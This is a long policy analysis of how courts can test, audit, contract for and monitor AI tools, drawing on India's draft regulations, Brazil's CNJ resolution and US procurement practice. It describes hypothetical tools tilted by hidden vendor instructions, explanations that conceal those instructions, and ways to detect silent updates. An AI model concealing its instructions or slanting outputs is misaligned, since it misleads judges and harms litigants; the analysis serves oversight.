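Hardly any court will spend 21,000 hours, about ten years of one person's work, testing a tool before buying it. A fault that appears once in 10,000 documents will therefore be found during ordinary use, if at all. The Los Angeles court's staff receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, so such a fault would affect about three of them. A program can easily check all 30,000 outputs for citations to cases that don't exist, but a person has to read the file to find a missed payment.

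Requiring a tool to make no mistakes in a test can fail a good tool. One that errs in 0.5% of cases is well inside a 1% limit, yet it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 cases. The court can instead use 473 cases and allow one mistake. Allowing retakes makes the test easier for a bad tool to pass. A tool that errs in exactly 1% of cases has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake, but if the vendor may try ten times with fresh files, the chance of at least one perfect result is 40%. A test report should therefore list the failed attempts.

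All of this assumes that the test files resemble the court's work. If 3% of a housing court's files are handwritten, a random sample of 300 contains about nine of them, and nine correct summaries rule out only error rates above 28%. Ruling out error rates above 1% would take about 300 handwritten files. Takshashila Institution wants separate results by caste, religion, sex, gender, disability, language and economic status, which is reasonable but multiplies the work. Testing ten languages to the 1% standard takes about 3,000 cases. Williams adds that a result on clean text does not transfer to a 500-page scanned record.

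Testing requires known right answers, which are scarce. Past cases are easy to use because a judge has already ruled on them, but a research tool may find the published ruling in its own library and repeat it. Recent or unpublished decisions avoid this problem. Lawyers also disagree about what a correct ruling is, and Williams notes that the answer can depend on jurisdiction and doctrine. Narrow questions, such as whether the summary mentions the rent payment or whether the quoted sentence is in the source, cause fewer disputes. A court could use another AI model to score whole drafts, but it would then have to test that model too.

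### Published error rates

The most frequently quoted figure, that commercial legal research tools give wrong or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, comes from a study by Magesh and colleagues. The American Bar Association cited the study in an ethics opinion in July 2024, so the tests are well over two years old, and AI models have improved greatly since. The same applies to the 58–82% error rate that Dahl and colleagues found when they asked general-purpose models about case law. Even when the commercial figure was new, it covered only a few products and one set of questions, with no breakdown by jurisdiction or type of document.

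Williams also describes a 2026 benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, who inserted errors into legal briefs and asked AI systems to find the bad citations. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. If it performed the same way on a draft ruling with 100 citations, ten of them wrong, it would flag about eight of the wrong ones and at least nine correct ones. A clerk would have to check 17 or more citations and would still miss about two errors. The systems reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but were unreliable on wrong page references and citations that misstate what a case held. Misstated holdings are probably the most dangerous of these errors in a ruling, because a quick search will confirm that the case exists. Newer models did not always invent less than older ones.

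Liu and colleagues measured checking rather than drafting, and there seems to be no public error rate for any tool that drafts rulings for judges. The assistant for Los Angeles default judgments comes closest, but its researchers mainly measured how accurate students were when they used it. Williams mentions another study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers to those of other professors, but the study measured which answers were better for students, not which were correct. A public database lists more than 2,200 incidents of invented citations and similar failures. This is a useful warning, but the count cannot be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many documents people wrote with AI.

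### After each update

A test result describes one version of a tool and can go out of date. The vendor may change the model or the instructions. According to research that Williams cites, a model's performance can also shift while its version name stays the same. Even if the tool does not change, answers that were right can become wrong when the legislature amends a statute.

Repeat tests can take less work than the first one. The court can keep a fixed set of files together with the approved version's outputs, run the files through the new version, and have people read only the cases where the substance differs. If 5% of 1,000 outputs differ, they read 50. A language model's outputs vary from one run to the next, so the court should first run the approved version twice to measure normal variation. The comparison will not find a fault that both versions share. The court should also replace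 some of the files each time, since the vendor has seen them.

Fixed files are also much better than live cases at revealing a small tilt. Exposing the eviction tool's eight-point tilt took 100 live summaries from before the change and 100 from after it, because tenants' cases differ so much. With the same files each time, only the tool's own variation remains. If that has a standard deviation of four points, the averages of two 20-file runs would typically differ by chance by only about 4 × √(2/20), or 1.3 points, so the drop of eight would be obvious.

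The harder problem is knowing when to test. Three legal scholars whom Williams cites recommend a benchmark that "reruns every quarter". On that schedule, an unannounced update would go untested for about six weeks on average. The instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were live for 16 hours. A quarterly test would almost certainly have missed them, while a small nightly test would have had about a two-in-three chance of running during those hours. Testing twenty files a night would cost little, at least for a tool that the court already pays for.

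India's draft does not require a new test after an update, though the authority may order audits more often than the yearly minimum. Brazil's resolution requires courts to check that a tool respects fundamental rights at every stage, including updates and retraining, but it does not specify how. Neither rule helps much if the vendor does not disclose the update.

### What an auditor can see

A periodic audit covers months of use. India's draft requires a technical, legal and ethical audit of every tool at least once a year. Brazil's committee is to write a protocol for auditing every system before launch and periodically afterwards, "whenever possible". An auditor with access to people and records can find things that no test of outputs would reveal, such as a subcontractor in Chennai or a former employee who can still edit the instructions. But the vendor usually knows when the auditor is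 coming. If it made a change in March and reversed it in April, an auditor who arrives in June will find it only in the logs.

| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How often the tool errs on the test files; whether changing one detail changes the result | The cause; rare faults; rules that the test files do not trigger |
| Logs and version history | What changed, when and by whom; which version produced a given ruling | Faults present from the first day; edits to the logs themselves |
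| Training data and legal sources | Missing courts, repealed statutes, reuse of court papers, test cases the tool had already seen | What the tool does with this material |
| Code, instructions and model | Hidden rules; a switch to a cheaper model | How the model will treat a file that nobody has tried |

Williams relies on earlier research by Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit because some failures show only in a model's internal behaviour. Williams concludes that output tests give a lower bound on the true failure rate. That is slightly too strong, since a test can also overstate the failure rate by chance, but it holds for faults that the test files never trigger. Suppose someone at the vendor has instructed the eviction tool to treat one property company's documents as especially reliable. A thousand test files that do not involve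 the company would not reveal this, but an auditor who read the tool's instructions would find it in minutes.

How much an auditor can learn from the code depends on the software. COMPAS is essentially a formula, so an expert could learn nearly everything about it from its weights. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and an auditor cannot learn from reading them how the model will summarise a lease. The auditor can, however, read the vendor's written instructions to the model, and a small edit to these can change how the tool behaves, as with Grok. An auditor who can obtain only one thing should probably ask for the instructions with their dated history rather than the model.

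The vendor may be unable to hand over the model, because a company that rents its models, as Learned Hand does, normally has neither their weights nor their training data. India's draft would make every contract require complete technical documentation of the system's architecture and training data. Read literally, this requirement would exclude most tools built on the leading commercial models.

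### The trade-secret objection

Vendors have real reasons to refuse inspection. Instructions that took a year to refine may fit on a few pages that a competitor could easily copy, and an auditor may later work for that competitor. Documents given to a public body can also become public. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores through Florida's open-records law, and a vendor might fear that its code could be released the same way, although such laws often exempt trade secrets. Courts also have a reason to keep the instructions confidential, since a litigant who knew them could write filings that exploit them.

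An auditor can still inspect a secret system without publishing how it works. The Takshashila Institution proposes independent auditors who have security clearance, are bound to confidentiality, and would work inside the isolated test environment where necessary. An auditor might read the tool's instructions on a computer that stays in the building, take no copies, and report whether the tool does what the vendor claims.

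A court can monitor updates without seeing the AI system's instructions. The vendor can send it a digital fingerprint of the instructions every day, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the fingerprint changes, the court knows the instructions have changed, though not how, and can rerun its tests. A dishonest vendor could compute the fingerprint from one file and run another, so an auditor would have to check on site from time to time that the two files match.

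The drawback of confidential inspection is that litigants must trust an auditor whose evidence they cannot see. The agreement should keep the code secret but allow the auditor to publish error rates, affected versions and faults that the vendor has not fixed. If the vendor could veto the report, the court might end up like Australia's federal courts, which knew that VIQ's investigation reports existed but could not read them. Before the audit begins, the contract has to settle what the auditor may publish.

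Brazil's resolution offers a useful compromise. The bar, prosecutors and public defenders are to have access to audit and monitoring reports and to the system's settings, while the public summary of an impact assessment may omit protected material. A public defender who learned that a summary tool handled handwritten files poorly could warn colleagues without seeing the code.

### Who may look inside

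The three sets of rules differ on whether outsiders may audit a system. India's draft requires "in-house" audits and forbids courts to share source code, algorithms or datasets with any third party "for an audit outside the Court premises". Takshashila Institution reads this as an absolute ban on external audit. It argues that the clause confuses confidentiality with the auditor's independence, since only the body that buys and uses a tool would be allowed to check it. Comments published by JNU, a university in Delhi, also criticise the combination of centralisation and institutional self-regulation, and the failure to evaluate the AI systems already in Indian courts. The draft would give each court's AI Secretariat a year to review those systems.

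The more natural reading is that court staff do the audit, but the wording may leave more room than its critics think. An outside expert who examined the code inside the court building would not be conducting an audit outside the premises, and "in-house" could describe the place as well as the people. One added sentence in the final text could settle the question, and there has been time to write it. The Court extended the comment deadline from 20 June to 15 July, according to The Indian Express' *Inside SC’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts*. The regulations were still a draft in late November, to judge by an article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026).

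In-house audits also require courts to have qualified auditors. A commentary published by Chambers, a legal publisher, expresses doubt that Indian courts have the technical capacity for specialised audits every year. It cites a February 2026 report, commissioned by the UN's development agency, which found that Indian courts had adopted AI in a largely ad hoc and poorly documented way. The Secretariats could hire data scientists, but courts that struggle to do so would be legally required to conduct audits without anyone qualified to do them.

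The resolution from Brazil's CNJ requires audits in proportion to a tool's impact, by practical means, and "without the obligation of unrestricted access to the source code", as long as there is transparency and control over the use of data and automated decisions. It defines auditability as openness to evaluation of a system's algorithms, data, design processes or results. Because of that "or", a tool that the court can test only from outside might qualify. Outside testing is realistic for courts that rent software, but it would do little against a hidden rule like the one favouring a property company. The word "unrestricted" leaves room for limited access, such as confidential inspection of the instructions. A court or the national committee can submit a tool's published accounts of its costs, performance and risks to an external audit, and courts can demand external audits of a vendor's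 data security, but neither step is compulsory.

UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, issued its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* in 2025. According to Odisha Plus (2025), an Indian regional news site, their principle of auditability includes the ability of external experts to examine a system's code, training data and outputs. That goes well beyond Brazil's rule on code and contradicts the usual reading of India's. Fortune (2024) reported that, in the draft guidelines, UNESCO had asked organisations to make sure the developer agrees to cooperate with outside audits they commission. The draft's demand is arguably more practical because it gives someone the job of ordering the audit, whereas openness to experts may go unused.

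The guidelines are not binding. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a reference point for national and local rules, so a vendor can refuse to follow the principle without consequence unless a court or legislature adopts it. India's Supreme Court took a different approach in the draft it published about half a year later.

Of the three positions, UNESCO's comes closest to what an audit needs, although no vendor that rents its models could open everything to inspection. A court could get most of the benefit by letting outside auditors read the instructions and logs in confidence and having its own staff test the outputs.

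### Why an explanation is not a test

India's draft bans unexplainable tools from processes that may affect a party's rights. According to Odisha Plus, UNESCO's guidelines advise against using a tool for substantive decisions if nobody can explain its rationale. Having the system generate an explanation of its own output may seem to meet such requirements.

Suppose a judge asks the slanted eviction tool why its summary gives the tenant only two sentences, and it replies that the tenant's answer was short and came without documents. That is true and sounds reasonable, but the tool would probably give the same explanation whether or not someone at the vendor had added the line about documented facts. The same system produces the explanation under the same instructions, which could include one not to mention them. The explanation may be accurate, but the judge cannot tell by reading it.

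The court could learn more by testing the tool. It could invent 20 tenants and give each the same defence in two forms, a lawyer's typed pleading and a short handwritten note. If the tool favoured neither form, each version would be equally likely to receive more space, and the typed one would do so in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. The court could not tell from such a result whether the cause was the vendor's instruction, the model itself or trouble reading handwriting. But it would know about the bias before using the tool on real tenants, and it could run the same 20 pairs after every update.

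Explanations are more useful when they point to something outside the system. If the tool reports that the landlord accepted rent on 3 May and links to the receipt, a clerk can open it.

A tool's statements about its own confidence also need testing. The Takshashila Institution wants every output to come with a confidence or uncertainty level, so that officers know which ones to check most carefully. That would help if the levels were right, but Dahl and colleagues found that models' expressed confidence did not track their accuracy. Today's models may do better, and a court can check by collecting 200 answers that the tool called 95% certain and counting the errors. About ten errors would be in line with the tool's claim. If there were 40, officers would be better off without the confidence level, because it would steer them away from the answers that most needed checking.

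## Contract terms and court-owned systems

A court that rents a hosted tool has no automatic right to read the tool's instructions, test its security or bring in an outside auditor. Unless a law like the EU's AI Act helps, the court has only the rights in its contract, which the vendor often writes. Learned Hand's *End User License Agreement* (2025), the standard licence of the company behind the Los Angeles pilot, shows which rights a court can give up. A reseller has posted it online. The signed Los Angeles contract is a separate document and may be stricter.

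The licence forbids customers to let anyone else use the product, so an outside auditor would need the company's consent to log in. It also bans security tests and any attempt to discover the product's "underlying ideas or algorithms". Court staff might therefore breach the licence if they entered pairs of invented tenants to find out whether the tool followed a hidden rule. The company may suspend a customer for such a breach, with or without notice.

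The court would also struggle to end the contract early. Its main ground for doing so is a serious breach that the company fails to fix within 30 days, but the company promises only not to materially reduce the service's "general functionality". A tool that gave tenants too little space would still function, so a court that discovered the imbalance might have to wait for the one-year term to end.

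The licence lets the company train AI models on customers' content, even after the contract ends, once it has aggregated the content and made commercially reasonable efforts to remove identities. Even without names, the facts of a custody dispute can identify a family. These terms are not unusual, because most of the text comes from a free template for all kinds of cloud software.

### What Regulation 46 would require

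India's draft starts from the court's needs instead. Regulation 46 lists twelve subjects that every court AI contract with a private company must cover, and adds duties to report incidents and accept continuous monitoring. The table groups the main terms by the misuse they counter.

| Term | Misuse it counters | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Right of the AI Secretariat to audit and inspect the system and its data | Tilted outputs, insiders' edits | A change that the vendor reverses before the inspection |
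| No use of court data beyond the job; no retraining on it without written approval | Reuse of court data | Secret copying; changes that use other data |
| Full technical documentation | Hidden defects | Faults that the vendor leaves out or does not know about |
| Hosting on the court's premises or in a sovereign cloud, one under national control | Reuse of data, foreign state orders, sudden shutdowns | Faults that arrive with the software |
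| Indemnity and a clear division of liability | Concealed defects, careless updates | Harm that nobody notices; a vendor that cannot pay |
| Incident reports "without delay" | Hidden defects, intruders | A vendor's decision to keep quiet |
| Court ownership of tools built on court data, or a permanent free licence | Lock-in | Dependence on a rented model underneath |

The hosting term is probably the strongest protection, because a vendor cannot easily read papers or change settings on a machine it does not control. But JAVS Viewer ran on courts' own computers and still carried a back door. The term can also be bypassed, because another regulation lets the authorities approve transfers of sensitive data to outside systems, and a chief justice can relax most of the rules for a particular system. A vendor with a popular product could refuse to sell without such an exemption.

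The indemnity protects the court, not the litigant. If a defective summary led to a tenant losing her home, the vendor would have to cover the court's liability, but courts rarely have to pay damages for a wrong ruling, so the vendor might pay nothing. The contract must also divide liability between court and vendor, but the draft does not say how. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, object that this leaves legal responsibility to commercial bargaining. They have a point, since two High Courts could buy the same tool and agree to divide liability in opposite ways.

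The ownership term would matter most when a court helps to design a product. Learned Hand's founder told Mihalovich and Johnson that his company would have to develop any module for Racial Justice Act petitions jointly with the court. Under the Indian draft rule, the court would own that module or could use it forever without paying. But if the module consists of instructions to a rented model, the court would own a few pages of text that might work badly with any other model. The draft rule also does not require the vendor to hand over working code. The National Center for State Courts' *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) more practically advises courts to secure access to the source code written for them, with documentation that a new developer can follow.

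### What the list leaves out

The largest gap concerns updates. Regulation 46 requires approval for retraining or modifying a model "using Court data". Under that term, a vendor would not need approval to rewrite the tool's instructions or move to a cheaper model without using court data. The contract must also cover "obligations of disclosure", which might include updates, but the draft doesn't specify what the vendor has to disclose.

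American guidance is better here. The National Center for State Courts wants vendors to announce planned model changes in advance and let courts test them. It also wants courts to reserve the right to refuse updates they have not vetted. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix F* (2026), a procurement guide from a policy organisation, recommends notice of any system change, fresh validation after updates and a right to refuse updates that change the system's "risk profile". Vendors could dispute what changes the risk profile, for example by describing three new lines of instructions as routine. It would be simpler to require notice of every change to the model, the instructions or the legal sources, and let the court decide which ones to test. Vendors could install urgent security fixes first and notify the court the same day.

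A right to refuse an update is of little use unless the old version keeps running, so the contract should let the court stay on the version it tested until the new one passes. This is expensive for the vendor, which would have to maintain dozens of versions if fifty courts froze theirs on different dates. The developer of the underlying model will also retire it eventually. A freeze of, say, 90 days would give a court time to rerun its test files without tying the vendor to an old model indefinitely. Learned Hand's standard licence discourages such freezes, because its promise to defend customers against copyright and similar claims does not apply if they used an old version and a newer one would have avoided the claim.

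The court also needs to be able to leave its vendor. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), which promotes better public purchasing, advises buyers to ask each vendor who owns the data and whether they can take it with them when the contract ends. Under Learned Hand's licence, the company deletes a customer's content within 60 days if the customer asks, and each side must "return or destroy" the other's confidential information. The company could satisfy that clause by destroying the information, even if the court needed its drafts and judges' settings for the next product. The National Center for State Courts recommends agreeing on the export format, help with migration and permanent deletion before signing. An IT agreement of the San Francisco Superior Court lets the court hire other suppliers for the same work and obliges the contractor to cooperate with them. Such terms would let a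 court run a second tool alongside the first before switching.

Learned Hand's sale to Clio suggests one more contract term, a right to leave without penalty if the vendor's ownership changes. Courts can ask bidders to name their investors and affiliates, as the National Center for State Courts advises, but the Los Angeles court could not have learned in February who would own Learned Hand in October.

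### Why a county court gets the standard form

Riverside's trial agreement is worth $10,000. If the vendor's lawyers charged $400 an hour and spent 30 hours negotiating special terms, their fees would be $12,000, so the vendor would lose money even if it had no objection to the terms. It would do better to offer the court only its standard contract.

Small courts often lack the staff to negotiate with vendors. DAKSH, an Indian research organisation that studies the courts, finds that court IT committees lack purchasing expertise, which leads to weak tender documents and little bargaining power. The Arizona Judicial Branch's review form for AI products covers a technical review, a legal review of the vendor's terms and the in-house expertise the product would need. A court with one technology officer would have trouble filling it in.

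Ordinary court contracts do give courts some useful powers. The general terms of Tulare County Superior Court, in a largely rural part of California, let the court audit records of performance and billing, enter the contractor's premises and interview its employees. Such interviews might have exposed VIQ's subcontractor in Chennai months earlier, because the staff were already complaining about it. The clause is less suited to software, because a vendor could argue that its instructions to a language model are not records of performance, and a small court would have to litigate to settle the question.

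Model clauses mean that each court does not have to draft its own. California has had a framework for this since 2011, when a law made its courts follow most of the purchasing rules for state agencies. The Judicial Council of California (2025) reports that it has revised the courts' contracting manual 14 times. Ventura County, for example, used a shared form, Ventura County Superior Court's *Standard Agreement*, in its tender for Microsoft licences.

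The Judicial Council of California's *GenAI Contract Provisions* offers all the state's courts sample terms for generative AI. The terms bar the vendor from training on confidential or non-public court data without written permission. A California court that signed Learned Hand's standard licence unchanged would therefore give up a protection the state's judicial branch had already drafted. The sample terms also make the vendor liable for hallucinations, meaning false or misleading output with no basis in real data. For higher-risk projects, they suggest access to security logs and a right to review the quality of training data and outputs.

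These clauses have gaps, however:

- Courts do not have to use them, and the stronger ones are only for consideration case by case.
- The vendor must give notice if it intends to add generative AI, but a switch from one model to another might not count.
- A summary that omits the tenant's rent payment may consist entirely of true sentences, so it is probably not a hallucination.

Joint purchasing gives the vendor a reason to accept a model clause, which on its own only saves the court time. If fifty courts each spent $10,000 under one contract, the same $12,000 of legal work would be 2.4% of the vendor's income from that contract, and a vendor that refused the terms would lose all fifty customers.

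A route for joint purchasing already exists. Learned Hand's sales page, *Join us in Empowering the Judiciary*, lists a cloud contract for 15 states, including California, Florida and Virginia, through NASPO ValuePoint, the purchasing cooperative of American state procurement officials. This general contract with many vendors appears to make the product easier to buy but not to set terms for court AI, though its master agreement may override parts of the company's licence. Courts could use the same route and attach their own conditions.

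The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, goes further and proposes that state governments adopt standard AI clauses and require a fact sheet from the vendor before awarding or renewing a contract. Repeating the requirement at renewal is sensible because by then the court may depend on the tool and find it hard to ask for anything new. Courts can also share the vetting by using the National Center for State Courts' *Due diligence survey*, a common set of questions for AI vendors. However, the centre produced the survey with the Thomson Reuters Institute, whose parent company is itself an AI vendor.

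### Whether the model developers accept such terms

A vendor can promise only what its suppliers allow, and Learned Hand depends on three large model developers. These developers can easily meet some of the terms. Their business contracts have generally excluded training on customers' data by default, and they offer dated model versions that stay fixed until they are retired. Google has also offered its Gemini models on machines in customers' own data centres, which might satisfy the hosting rule.

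Open-ended liability and disclosure of training data are much harder to obtain. There seems to be no public example of a leading developer accepting every term in a list like Regulation 46 for a court. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 suggests that courts may have little room to negotiate, since Microsoft, a far bigger customer than any court system, restricted its use of the model when the data-retention terms changed. techUK, a British trade association whose members include many of the sellers, concedes that questions about liability, model drift and data ownership go unanswered in conversations with vendors every day.

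Indian courts might get better terms than most courts, because together they would be a very large customer. But the draft leaves each High Court to approve and buy its own tools. If the Apex Body negotiated one set of terms with each large developer, and the High Courts bought on those terms, a developer would have more to lose by refusing. Some might refuse anyway, and the courts would have to accept either a weaker product or weaker terms.

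### The vendors' case

Vendors have a good argument against unlimited liability. The judge decides the case and can reject the draft, but American judges are immune from damages for their rulings. A litigant's lawyer would therefore sue the vendor, as the only party who could pay, and the vendor would be insuring the judge's mistakes as well as its own. If a vendor faced a 1% chance each year of a $20 million claim, the expected cost would be $200,000 a year, nearly two thirds of the roughly $314,000 that the Los Angeles court agreed to pay. The vendor would have to raise its price sharply or leave the market, and courts might be left with two or three giant companies that could absorb the risk. Unlimited liability for a start-up would also add little protection, because the company can pay only what it owns or has insured.

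Vendors also have reasons to limit testing. An unannounced security test on a shared service could interrupt work in other courts, and a customer who extracted the system's instructions could sell them to a rival. These concerns justify rules for tests, such as requiring a separate test account and advance notice, but not a ban.

Learned Hand's licence caps most liability at twelve months' fees. That is defensible for an ordinary drafting error that a careful judge should catch, but much less so when a vendor hides a known defect or breaches the contract by training on sealed papers. The template behind the licence allows for this distinction, with a higher cap for some claims and no cap for others, but the company's key terms assign no claims to either category. A court could accept the basic cap for drafting errors, ask for a higher one backed by insurance for data breaches, and refuse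 any cap for deliberate misconduct. The Council on Criminal Justice also wants vendors to indemnify agencies for civil-rights violations that a system causes. That would give a vendor a reason to test for bias, but it seems a lot to ask of one paid $10,000.

### Building the system instead

A court can avoid much of this bargaining by running its own system. Orange County's superior court in California built EVA, a chatbot that answers staff questions about procedure. About half of the court's entry-level staff had been in their jobs for less than two years, and no suitable product was on sale. EVA searches a collection of the court's procedures and cites its sources. Staff rate answers with a thumbs up or down, and experts in each area correct the collection. According to the National Center for State Courts, staff now do most of the upkeep as part of their existing jobs. The court never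 did a formal cost-benefit analysis, and its former chief financial and administrative officer says that buying might be cheaper for a court starting today.

EVA is an easy case because a wrong answer about a filing form does far less harm than a slanted ruling, and a supervisor can usually correct it. The centre strongly recommends that courts not build their own generative AI systems. It suggests hybrids instead, such as buying a model and running it on hardware the court controls.

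The eviction tool could be a hybrid of this kind if it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The court would run the model on its own server and write its own instructions. Nobody outside the court could change or withdraw the model or read the files, and the court could test the same version for years. An auditor could read every instruction without asking a vendor.

Most of the cost of a court-owned system is staff. Suppose a suitable server costs $100,000 a year, including power and replacement, and the court needs two engineers at $180,000 each. One court would then spend $460,000 a year, not counting a legal database or testing, compared with about $314,000 for the Los Angeles pilot. If fifty courts shared the system and needed four servers, the total would be $760,000, or $15,200 each. That is close to what Riverside pays for its trial, so the choice between building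 and buying depends heavily on whether courts act together. With only two engineers, every court on the system would depend on one person if the other left.

Some dependence on companies remains. A private developer trained the model, perhaps on data it has never disclosed, and the court inherits any slant the model acquired in training. The court still needs chips and probably a licence for a commercial legal database. Open-weight models also tend to trail the best closed ones, so the court may give up some quality for control. Ordinary software can create dependence too. Nevada's courts built a portal that uses AI to look for signs of fraud in the finances of people under guardianship. They developed it themselves on purchased software, but found the software too inflexible and had to move the portal to another product.

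In India, a government body, the National Informatics Centre, helps build the AI tools that courts use. According to the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, courts use these tools for transcription, translation, legal research and finding defects in electronic filings, with support from the Centre and the engineering institute IIT Madras. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the government to do more of this work because they fear that courts will come to depend on foreign technology companies that answer to shareholders.

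Public ownership would reduce the risk of abuse by vendors but create another risk, since the National Informatics Centre belongs to the electronics ministry and the government is a party to many of the cases. The contract terms in Regulation 46 apply only to private entities, which the Supreme Court of India's draft regulations define as bodies that no government owns, controls or manages. The centre could therefore supply a drafting tool without the mandatory terms on inspection, retraining and ownership. A written agreement would bind the centre to the same terms, and the courts could sign one without waiting for the final regulations.

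## Incident reports, suspension and remedies for litigants

Some faults will reach live cases even if a court has a strict contract or runs the system on its own server. Suppose a court transcribes its hearings with a hosted tool, and an update makes the tool drop words when someone speaks quietly or two people talk at once. In one eviction hearing a tenant says "I did not get the notice", and the transcript reads "I did get the notice". A lawyer preparing her appeal spots this ten weeks later. In those ten weeks, at 40 hearings each working day, the tool has transcribed 2,000 hearings.

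### Who reports the missing word

The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations allow automated transcription only if a designated officer reviews each transcript and certifies it as accurate. An officer who reads the text without listening to the recording will probably overlook the missing "not", because the sentence makes sense without it. The officer supervising the tool must also immediately report any malfunction with potential legal consequences to the court's AI Secretariat. That officer may be the one who certified the faulty transcript. Even an honest officer might hesitate to report it, so the final rules should protect anyone who reports their own mistake. They could also give lawyers and litigants a way to report faults, since a lawyer found the error in this example. The draft would let each High Court create complaint forms for this.

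Resolution 615 of Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) requires courts to report every adverse event to the national committee within 72 hours of identifying it, with a description, the causes and the corrective measures. The deadline is useful, but a court can rarely establish the cause in three days when the vendor holds the logs. It may guess at the cause, or put off "identifying" the event until it knows more. Letting courts file a short first report and add the cause later would avoid this.

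Brazil requires courts, but not vendors, to report incidents, so a vendor that noticed the fault in its own logs would not have to report it unless its contract said so. India's draft requires the vendor to report "without delay". It also counts a substantial risk of harm as an AI incident. Brazil counts only incidents that affect the system's operation, data security or the service, so a Brazilian court could decide that one missing word does not qualify.

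### How other courts find out

A faulty update to a hosted tool may reach every customer on the same day. Other courts then immediately need to know the vendor, the version and the symptom, even if nobody has found the cause. Under India's draft, the Secretariat would record the incident in a database and pass the "relevant findings and learnings" to the other High Courts and the Apex Body. The draft sets no deadline, so a Secretariat that waited for findings could take months to warn them. A High Court that had not yet adopted the regulations might have no Secretariat to receive the warning, though the Apex Body could write to its chief justice.

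Brazil's committee receives reports from all the courts and could connect two complaints about the same product, but it has no explicit duty to warn other courts. CNJ's public list of AI applications must show which ones courts have suspended, so a court that checks the list could find out.

A case in England shows what can happen when warnings about software stay inside the organisation that runs it. According to the BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* (2025), case-management software sometimes hid medical records and other evidence from the files used in court. The software was not AI, and the courts' own administration ran it. Senior technical staff had warned about data problems from 2019, but managers decided not to tell judges and lawyers, reasoning that this was "more likely to cause more harm than good". A whistleblower's complaint led to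 an internal report in November 2024, which was later leaked.

The courts service told the Law Gazette that only a small number of documents had been inaccessible, that they would have been available by other means, and that it had found no evidence of any effect on outcomes. The evidence for this is thin, though it may be true of most cases. Staff flagged 609 benefit appeals from a three-month period and examined 109, one of which had a "potentially significant impact". If those 109 were typical, five or six of the 609 had a problem of that kind, and the fault lasted for years. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, called for a full investigation. An incident database would not have helped much if only the same managers could read it. India's draft is better on this point because it would include incidents in each court's AI register and in a published annual report, subject to confidentiality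 and security.

### Who can switch the tool off, and what replaces it

Under India's draft, the supervising officer could act fastest, since they may reject any output and could refuse to certify more transcripts. The powers to suspend the whole tool are less clear. The regulation that deals most directly with suspension applies to banned uses, after "due enquiry", and transcription is a permitted use. For other faults, the Secretariat must start "remedial measures without delay", which presumably include suspension. The High Court's AI Committee can also direct remedies, but it has to meet only once every three months. If it took six weeks to act, the tool would process another 1,200 hearings.

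Brazil's resolution calls for corrective measures when a tool proves biased or conflicts with the resolution's principles, which include reliability. These measures range from temporary suspension, immediate or scheduled, to permanent removal. The court that runs the tool seems to make the decision. The national committee can set a deadline for correcting a breach, but in response to an incident report it can only recommend action.

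The bar or prosecutors can petition the committee to consider an audit, and when they do, they may see the tool's impact assessment. But the transcription tool would normally have no assessment, because Brazil treats transcription as low-risk if a person makes the final check.

Courts still need transcripts when a tool is out of use. India's draft would require every High Court to keep a fall-back protocol, with manual or other alternatives, and to test it periodically. When a tool fails or a court suspends it, the Secretariat would have to activate the protocol and notify the AI Committee within 24 hours. That notice goes to the judges who oversee the tools, not to litigants. Brazil's resolution seems to have no equivalent.

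A fall-back plan would fail quickly if the court had not prepared to carry it out. Forty 90-minute hearings a day produce 60 hours of audio. If typing up an hour of speech takes about four hours, the court would need 30 full-time typists, and it may have let its typists go when it bought the tool. It would do better to keep recording and transcribe only the hearings that someone needs, such as those under appeal. It could also return to the version it used before the update, if the vendor still runs it.

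### What the court must have kept

To find the affected cases, the court needs records that it began keeping before anything went wrong.

| Record | What it shows | India's draft | Brazil's resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the court used the tool | Whose hearings to check | A declaration for any AI use by the court | An automatic label in the system's logs |
| Versions and dates | When the fault began and ended | No explicit rule | The case system lists models and versions; courts review the list yearly or after significant changes |
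| Original recording | What the tenant said | Left to other rules | Left to other rules |
| Output before anyone edited it | Whether the tool or a person dropped the word | No explicit rule | Automatic operating logs, where technically possible, for high-risk tools only |

The recording matters most, because without it nobody can restore a "not" missing from the transcript. Deleting the audio once an officer has certified the transcript protects privacy, but the court then loses its only means of correcting errors. Brazil has a similar conflict over prompts. Its rules direct courts to buy generative tools that can delete a user's history or never store it, which protects judges' half-formed thoughts but deprives investigators of evidence they may need. According to the December 2025 minutes of CNJ's committee, 44% of Brazilian courts kept no repository of prompts.

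When someone uses a personal account, most of these records never reach the court. If a judge's clerk transcribed hearings with an app on a private phone, the court would have no list of the hearings affected. Even if the app's maker announced the fault publicly, nobody could tell which litigants to contact.

In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), a man appealed to an Argentine court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, against a robbery conviction and a sentence of two and a half years. The trial judge had left in his ruling a chatbot's line offering a passage "ready to copy and paste". That passage rejected the defence's objections to the two most important pieces of evidence. The appeal judges did not know which chatbot he had used or what he had asked it, so they could not trace his reasoning, and they annulled the judgment. The defence had not raised the point, and the judges wrote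 that without the stray line they would never have discovered that he had used a chatbot.

### How long it takes to check old cases

Prosecutors and courts have carried out large reviews after failures of ordinary software. Denmark's review most closely resembles the transcription example. Danish police obtain phone records from telecoms companies, and a police unit converts them into a readable format. In 2018 and 2019 it emerged that the conversion had lost rows of data. The police and the chief prosecutor told lawyers' organisations in June 2019, and at first every police district was to compare the number of rows in the original and converted files. Other kinds of error then appeared, including wrong positions for phone masts. In August, after faults were also found in the telecoms companies' own data, the chief prosecutor stopped the use of phone data in court for two months.

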